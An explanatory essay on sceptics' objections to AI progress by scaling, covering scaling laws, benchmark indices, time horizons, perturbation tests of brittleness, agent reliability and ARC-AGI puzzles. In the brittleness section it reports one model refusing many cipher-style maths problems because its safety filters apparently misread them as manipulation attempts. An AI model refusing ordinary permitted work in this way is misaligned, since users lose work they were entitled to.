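# Brittleness, Benchmark Artefacts and Unreliability as Objections to Progress by Scaling

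## What is claimed for scaling, and what do the sceptics object?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation (compute) to train it. The models are mostly large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Since about 2020, developers have been able to estimate in advance how much a bigger training run will improve a model's predictions. Bigger models have also scored higher on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and many people in the industry conclude that capability grows steadily with scale and will keep growing. Sceptics raise three technical objections: the models are brittle, part of the measured gain comes from how people make and run the tests, and the models stay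 unreliable even at tasks they can do.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average prediction error from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used in training. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model assigns every correct token a probability of 1.

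*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the early study by Kaplan and colleagues, fitted a simple power law: if developers divide their compute well between model size and training time, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.052. Ten times the compute therefore takes about 11% off the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the picture in 2022 with a model they named Chinchilla, and their formula is now the usual one:

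$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is a constant that scaling cannot reduce, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the error from a model being too small to hold all the patterns in language, and the D term is the error from training on a limited amount of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the values fitted on more than 400 models as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. At these values, doubling the parameters cuts the N term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the D term by about 18%. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two terms are roughly 0.08 and 0.16. The part of the loss that scaling can still remove is therefore already small, and each further doubling removes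 less than the last.

Developers can fit such a law to many small training runs and forecast the loss of a large one before training it, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes. The forecast depends on the law's assumptions. The Chinchilla formula treats every training token as new to the model, but developers now often train on the same data several times, and that paper adds a correction for the repetition. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) tests its fits on a larger model held out from the fitting, and finds signs that size and data interact in a way the three separate terms leave out. These problems don't invalidate scaling laws, but a scaling law is a regression with a good record, and a developer who changes the data or the training recipe has to fit it again.

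The formula predicts an average over tokens, not success at any task. Whether a model gets a sum right may depend on one token in several hundred, so a right or wrong answer hardly changes the average. The best illustration is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026 and written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who defends scaling. The paper reports losses on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to about 45%. Over that range of losses, the models went from holding fluent conversations to producing new mathematics, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

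### Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons

Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what models can do and to compare them. Benchmarks have steered the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and that the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The weakness of benchmarks as long-run measures is saturation, which happens when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

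The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation. It is a statistical index from the research organisation Epoch AI, and according to Epoch AI's *Overview* it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

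C is the capability of model m (its ECI), D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. This α is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates C, D and α together, and Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same gain in ECI raises expected scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on the WeirdML benchmark, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Because benchmark scores are the only input, a flaw that many benchmarks share also affects the index.

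A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then places the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A model that works through a task in this way is called an agent, and it attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the agent's success against human task length and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

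A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, or that it succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded inconsistently on the rest. Horizons also differ between fields. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The longest horizons are now measured very imprecisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's confidence interval for the latter stretched from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that its tasks cannot measure horizons reliably above 16 hours.

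### Three claims inside "steady growth"

Talk of steady growth combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is about what current models can do, on which tasks, and how often. The second is about the rate of growth. According to METR's review of the AI company Anthropic, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The third is a forecast that growth will continue. Pachocki, for example, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be.

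Suppose benchmarks overstate, by a factor of ten, the length of real task that a model can handle. The level claim would then be badly wrong. But if the factor stayed at ten, the error would not affect the rate claim, because each doubling on the benchmark would still be a doubling at work. The measured rate is too high only if the factor grows over time. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. Even if the level and rate are both right, a forecast can fail because the trend stops.

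### The objections and the people who press them

A model is brittle if its performance changes a lot when the task changes in a way that should not matter, such as new wording or different names in a word problem. Brittleness threatens the level claim first, because a score then holds only for the exact form of the question. It also threatens the forecast if larger models are no less brittle.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has pressed this objection the longest. R&D World reports his view that models often fail on things unlike those they were trained on, a point he dates back to 1998, and that scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, which ran out. The fullest recent statement is a February 2026 reply to an essay in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues, who had argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. In the long version of that reply, *Rumors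 of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus hold that the term always meant flexible competence in new situations. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train on the tests or on close imitations, so a high score does not show whether a model is generalising or recognising patterns. They add that different processes can produce the same output. In one comparison, language models often matched people's verdicts on the reliability of news sources, but stayed confident where the people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

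One can accept much of this and still hold the growth claim. The reply is about whether a system counts as generally intelligent, and a system can fall short of that and still improve every few months. The argument from different processes is also hard to use alone, because a difference that matters should cause a failure somewhere, and that failure would then be the evidence.

François Chollet, the computer scientist who created ARC-AGI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that enough training data can produce skill at almost any fixed task, so researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns new ones. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine, and that researchers should vary the task to see whether the apparent ability holds. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun,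 a Turing Award winner, as saying that scaling language models alone will not reach human level, and that they retrieve solutions rather than invent them. The claim about retrieval is hard to defend after the mathematics that models produced in 2026.

An evaluation artefact is a part of a score that comes from how a test was made, run or scored rather than from the ability it is meant to measure. If the questions, or close equivalents of them, were in the training data, the score is too high. If the answer key is wrong, the score is usually too low. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* cites a 43% error rate in the first version of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for known errors like these. Artefacts threaten the level claim whether they make scores too high or too low. They threaten the rate claim when they grow or shrink from one generation of models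 to the next, for example if each new model had seen more of the tests. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, is the critic to read on this, though a fairly mild one. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and Hardt has also studied why they have driven progress anyway.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Two agents may each complete 80% of a set of tasks, but one may fail the same fifth every time while the other fails at random. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but has to check everything the second one does. Sceptics can accept that average scores are growing and still object that a high average does not show that a system can work unsupervised.

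Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and tested 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only modestly. Larger models were better in some respects but sometimes less consistent from run to run. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and that very high accuracy might make the other measures irrelevant, though they think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999%. They also acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly even if it lags behind accuracy. A straight line through their data would reach full reliability in three years, but they reject this extrapolation because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

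### The case for the defence

Defenders of scaling can argue that the loss curve has been predictable enough for companies to base very large training runs on it, and OpenAI reports that progress on it keeps bringing gains in general ability. They can also argue that what looked like the end of scaling was a pause. Headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, GPT-4.5 disappointed many people the following February, and GPT-5 then used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the initial, text-predicting stage of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the pause to a shortage of chips and to companies finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. OpenAI's loss figures, which fall steeply in 2026, fit a pause better than an end to scaling.

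Costs have also fallen. Even Marcus (2026), who predicts financial collapse in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, notes that prices are lower than they were three years ago and concedes that there is "an argument that things are improving" on reliability.

By late 2026, the models were also producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, which OpenAI says began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model of November 2026, built a working prototype operating system from an empty folder, coordinating more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. It scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, and Anthropic says its skill with robots extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained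 on. Its sister model, Mythos 5.2, accurately predicted the structure of 28 of the 34 viral protein shells it attempted. On AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business workflows, the best score was still only 53.9%.

Results like these are difficult to explain as artefacts, because the training data could not have contained the answer to an open problem. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, since one success in many attempts is enough to prove a theorem.

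Scaling's share of the progress is less clear than either camp tends to suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet by Lee's figures, the time horizon rose about ninetyfold between those models, from four minutes to about six hours. Most of that gain must have come from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step before answering. Marcus now makes a related argument, reported in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), that companies no longer just enlarge their models but also wrap them in conventional software, and do not like to admit it. One study estimated that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop, though a share of code is a poor measure of how much that infrastructure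 contributes to the assistant's ability. Whether an ability comes from the model or the software around it matters little to users, but it does matter to forecasters. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, and it attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to the use of AI in the research itself. If that is right, a forecast that only extends the compute curve leaves out much of what is now driving progress.

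## Does rewording a question change a model's answer?

Researchers look for brittleness mainly with perturbation tests, which change a task's wording or setting while keeping its correct answer. They rewrite every question in a benchmark by some rule, such as adding typos or swapping the names, and compare a model's scores on the original and rewritten versions. If the score falls, the model was relying on something in the original that should not have mattered.

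That conclusion only follows if the rewriting preserves the question's difficulty as well as its answer. Larger numbers make a sum harder, and an extra sentence can make a clear question ambiguous. The researchers also need to know how much the score varies without any rewriting, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Most disputes about these tests are about whether anything changed besides what the researchers meant to change.

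### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple ran the best-known perturbation test, *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Scores also varied between sets of 100 new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning. But the strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

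The statistical evidence was weaker than it looked. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so for a model with a true accuracy of 90%, it has a standard error of three percentage points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, used the paper as a case study in how to test such differences. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in their appendix that, under the blog post's assumptions, the drops they report are not statistically significant.

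Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight of the 20. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight. The causes of failure also varied. One small model seemed to lose track of which number belonged to which object, another struggled with arithmetic on large numbers, and only two seemed to depend purely on patterns from training. The rerun weakens the original claim, but it provides little evidence about current models because all 20 models are small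 and old.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a far bigger effect with another set of questions, GSM-NoOp, in which each question includes a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the accuracy of Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

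*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether irrelevant clauses still lower newer models' scores. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the post's author used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distracting clauses, which produced 945 usable questions. On these, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped about as much as those of the 2024 models had. But many of the clauses arguably did change the problem. In one, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the points total. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, scores dropped by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

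This is good evidence that a badly made perturbation can look like brittleness, but weaker evidence that models aren't brittle. A language model selected the clauses, and it may have kept ones that language models easily ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and a second model kept 36%, though the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Few readers would leave five small kiwis out of the count, so ambiguity can't explain every failure in the original test.

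### The Alice in Wonderland problems

A much simpler design avoids most of these difficulties. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built their test around one puzzle, which they first released in 2024. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Only the two numbers change between versions, and neither goes above seven.

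Nezhurina and colleagues ran every version at least 30 times on each model. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, with three styles of instruction. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, while most other models stayed below 40%. The researchers also asked easier questions about the same families, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The models answered these well and the swings between versions mostly disappeared, so the cause cannot have been trouble reading the numbers or adding them up.

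Accuracy on the Alice problems swings from nearly 0% to nearly 100% between versions that barely differ, and swings that large are very unlikely to be chance. This makes the problems the clearest demonstration of brittleness in the models of 2024. However, Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few variations, and failure on one family of puzzles may not be representative of how models perform on other tasks.

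The journal version adds reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These did much better on average, but many still had scores that varied widely between versions of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and 59% on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 73% and 0.3% on the same tests. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the Alice problems, and their scores varied only slightly between versions, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had been trained on similar puzzles. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to train reasoning models, also found that the models it tested that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning still had scores that varied between versions, and that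 the leading commercial models did much better than them.

### Brittlebench

The tests described so far use arithmetic and one puzzle. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 kinds of perturbation and six multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. It sorts most of the perturbations into four groups. Word-level changes are typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. For paraphrases, GPT-4o reworded the question, and human annotators and a model checked the results.

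They tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions and the percentage points it lost under each kind of change. All figures are for prompts with no worked examples. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
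| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.6 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.1 |

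*Brittlebench* reports a maximum drop of 12% in its abstract and about 21% in its conclusion, but those are worst cases. A typical change lowers a model's score by one to four points. Combining changes lowers scores more, and some pairs cut the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by up to 45%. Rewording the question, which is what most people mean when they call a model brittle, barely lowered scores, except for GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues note that this result may overstate the models' robustness, because a paraphrase written by a language model may be easier for a language model to process.

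*Brittlebench* also splits the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from hard questions and a part that comes from wording. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let D stand for the question and P for the version of its wording. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{hard questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

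The hard-questions part measures how much the average success rate across wordings differs between questions. The wording part measures how much the result on one question changes between wordings, averaged over the questions. Suppose two models each get half their answers right, so each has a total variance of 0.25. The first answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, so all its variance comes from hard questions. The second answers every question correctly in half of its wordings, so all its variance comes from wording.

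Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. This does not mean that half of a score depends on wording. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it has to guess, and a stray quotation mark can change the guess. Models that get about half the questions right are probably guessing a lot, so a large wording share may partly reflect missing knowledge. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high share on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, but GPQA tests graduate-level science, and guessing seems a more likely explanation for the smaller models' results on it. The formula also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. That holds for the open-weight models, which the researchers scored directly from the probabilities of the options. A commercial model's answers can vary between identical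 runs, and the formula would count that variation as an effect of wording.

In *Brittlebench*, a single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but some of these models were practically tied to begin with, so almost any disturbance could reverse their order. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 4B averaged 55.96% and Qwen3 8B 55.97%. Quotation marks and blank lines reshuffled the models considerably (rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 without worked examples, where 1 means no change), while split words and spaces around punctuation mostly left the order alone (0.87 to 0.91). Readers already had reason to distrust a leaderboard lead of a point or two, but a lead of 20 points is safe.

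### Stable scores and unstable answers

A small change in a model's score can hide many changed results. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and rewording them turns 60 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right. The score falls by only half a percentage point, although 115 results have changed.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this happening in current models. They put meaningless strings of letters, about 10,000 tokens of them, in front of questions from four benchmarks. Since a model may flip an answer by chance, they asked each question 20 times with the strings and 20 times without, and estimated the probability of a right answer in each case. If Δᵢ is the change in that probability for question i, the change in the total score is the plain average of all the Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel. Their measure of instability averages the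 sizes instead:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Sampling noise would put this above zero even if there were no real effect, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling the runs without strings and subtracted it.

Six of the eight models answered without reasoning steps, and GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of those six. Its overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and its instability was between 1.4 and 4.9 points. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, its chance of a right answer fell by 4 to 12 points. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 points overall on GPQA, but 53 points in the worst-affected tenth. Putting gibberish before the questions raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points, even though the gibberish contained no information about science.

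Badly written questions don't seem to cause the flips. Zhang and colleagues had three models flag ambiguous questions, and ambiguity had no relation to how much the results changed. The flips were also particular to each model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation between one model's changes and another's averaged 0.00, whereas two halves of the same model's runs correlated at 0.73 on average. So each model has its own weak spots, and noise doesn't explain them. Results changed somewhat more on questions where the model had been unsure to begin with, which fits the guessing explanation, but the correlation was only 0.21.

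*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes a search for small edits that make one chosen model fail without affecting others. On MMLU questions, the edits cut the chosen model's accuracy by 38 to 44 points. The models that the search was designed to spare lost at most four points, and models that played no part in the search lost at most ten. Some edits damaged technical terms that the question depended on, so they arguably changed the task. Others were as mild as substituting a near-synonym or changing a capital letter. Because the search looked for worst cases, the results don't show how often an ordinary user would run into one.

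When rewording changes individual answers but the gains and losses cancel out, it does little to weaken the claim of steady growth, because that claim rests on total scores. The changes matter more to anyone who relies on a single answer, especially when using an agent, because one changed step can lead to an irreversible action.

### Does brittleness shrink as models improve?

The gap between the leading models and the rest is widest in competition mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 perturbations to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by up to 54% for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the altered text as an attempt to manipulate the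 model.

Many of these perturbations are closer to ciphers than to rewordings. One writes the problem in a grid, running left to right and right to left in alternate rows. Another mixes two problems together letter by letter. The prompt explains the rule, and the model has to decode the text before starting on the mathematics. Every model did fairly well when the change only substituted words, but the open-weight models' accuracy fell sharply when it scrambled letters, which are awkward input for a system that reads text in tokens. Golikov and colleagues also stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, which penalises slow decoding. The gap is real, but it probably reflects difficulty with deciphering more than sensitivity to wording.

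In another experiment, they left the problems unaltered, so the models had nothing to decipher. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem that came after others, so size alone did not prevent the decline. The commercial models were less affected.

Some other results that people might cite here are weak evidence. *RIDE* (2025) reports that commercial models generally lose less when AIME problems change, but it rewrote the problems to be harder and used only 30 of them. DeepSeek-V3.1's relative loss of 5.6% amounts to one question, and GPT-3.5's 67% to two. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) is more useful because it separates edits that leave the method of solution the same from edits that make the problem harder. Most models lost a little on the first kind and a lot on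 the second. An earlier study, whose best model was GPT-4, had found relative drops of 58% to 80% on modified problems from the same benchmark. *MATH-Perturb* found no drops that large in newer models on the first kind of edit, and presents this as progress.

*Brittlebench* reports contrary evidence. Llama's 70-billion-parameter models lost almost as much accuracy as the 8-billion one, Qwen3 32B lost slightly more than Qwen3 4B, and GPT-5 lost the most on average. But a weak model has less accuracy to lose. The two commercial models also had to answer with a single letter and little or no reasoning, and few people use them that way for difficult questions.

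Reasoning before answering helps, but how much varies widely. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the loss in its worst tenth of questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. A low setting of built-in reasoning made GPT-5.4 nearly as steady as GPT-5.5, though higher settings did not remove the remaining failures. Reasoning helps much less against typos and other word-level changes, since a model can misread the question and then reason correctly about the wrong one. In *Brittlebench*, reasoning reduced Claude 4.5 Opus's average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 GSM8K questions from 42% to 90%, but that one kind of typo still lowered it to 70%.

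Training can also make a model more sensitive to irrelevant text, even as its score rises. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before the later stages of its training and 78.5% after them. On its worst tenth of questions, irrelevant text lowered the score by 24.5 points before those stages and by 40.7 points after. Part of the larger drop may be because a higher-scoring model has more points to lose.

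These results favour the defenders of scaling on the kinds of test that made the objection famous. Swapped numbers and irrelevant clauses no longer have much effect on the leading models, at least when the clauses really are irrelevant. The remaining sensitivity usually lowers overall scores by a few points, and there is little sign that it shrinks with model size alone. The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, so the results may already be out of date.

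### Are people any steadier?

People are sensitive to wording too, which is why pollsters choose their phrasing carefully. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary this much when only the names change. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the Alice problem, and Golikov and colleagues call their ciphers trivial for anyone with pen and paper. All three groups treat these claims about people as obvious, but a study that gave people and models the same reworded questions would be better evidence.

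That study matters more for some tests than for others. It is hard to imagine an adult who nearly always solves the Alice puzzle with one number of brothers and almost never with another. A class of schoolchildren might well be misled by some of the irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp, or score a few points differently on two sets of similar sums. The ciphers require copying a competition problem out of a grid letter by letter, which is tedious, and many people would make a mistake before they reached the mathematics.

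The comparison with people is relevant to whether models reason as people do. It matters less to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, who mostly needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong. A teacher can often tell in advance which exam question will confuse a class, but reading a question gives little warning of the flips that Zhang and colleagues found, because ambiguity did not predict them and each model failed on different questions.

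## Do models fail on problems unlike their training data?

Perturbation tests use questions close to ones that models have already seen. Many sceptics expect models to fail worse on new kinds of problems, because they think language models only interpolate, which means filling in between known examples. For example, a curve fitted to March and May temperatures gives a good estimate for April but a poor one for December. If models work like this, more training data will fill in more gaps but won't help with problems outside the range of the data, and the gains from scaling will eventually run out.

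The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind Chollet's puzzles, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models that answer without reasoning steps can only memorise and blend patterns from training. It says these models therefore fail on new tasks, even elementary ones. The foundation accepts that models that reason before answering can adapt somewhat, but thinks they do so only in fields that their training covered well and where a computer can check the answers.

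Taken literally, the claim about interpolation is false. In geometry, a new point x interpolates the training examples x₁ to xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1$$

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new data almost never lie within the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training examples) once each example has more than about 100 dimensions, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Modern models handle inputs with far more dimensions than that, so in this sense they extrapolate nearly all the time, and often correctly. The sceptics need a looser meaning of "new", such as a problem that no method in the training data can solve.

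Under that definition, a model would refute the argument by repeatedly solving such problems without a person supplying the method. A sceptic can always reply afterwards that something similar must have been in the training data, and nobody can search trillions of tokens to rule it out. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which problems count as new. They can invent puzzles for the purpose or use problems that no one has solved.

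### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and none needs language or factual knowledge. People take about 30 seconds per task, but LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that they averaged only 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search. Language models improved only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite enormous growth in scale. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored up to 87.5%. Bigger pretraining runs alone had barely helped, as sceptics said, but o3's score showed that this was not a limit on language models.

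ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 but combined several rules in one task, which raised the average human solving time to about 300 seconds. Leading models initially scored in the low single digits. In 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and no goal, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how economically the player learns. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, then

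$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where a person takes 10 scores 1% on that level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model reached 1%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see why two slightly later models still failed. According to a summary by the blogger ddxgz, the models sometimes identified what one action did but couldn't turn it into a rule for the whole game, and sometimes applied ideas from other games in their training data. Both failures are what we would expect if the interpolation argument is right.

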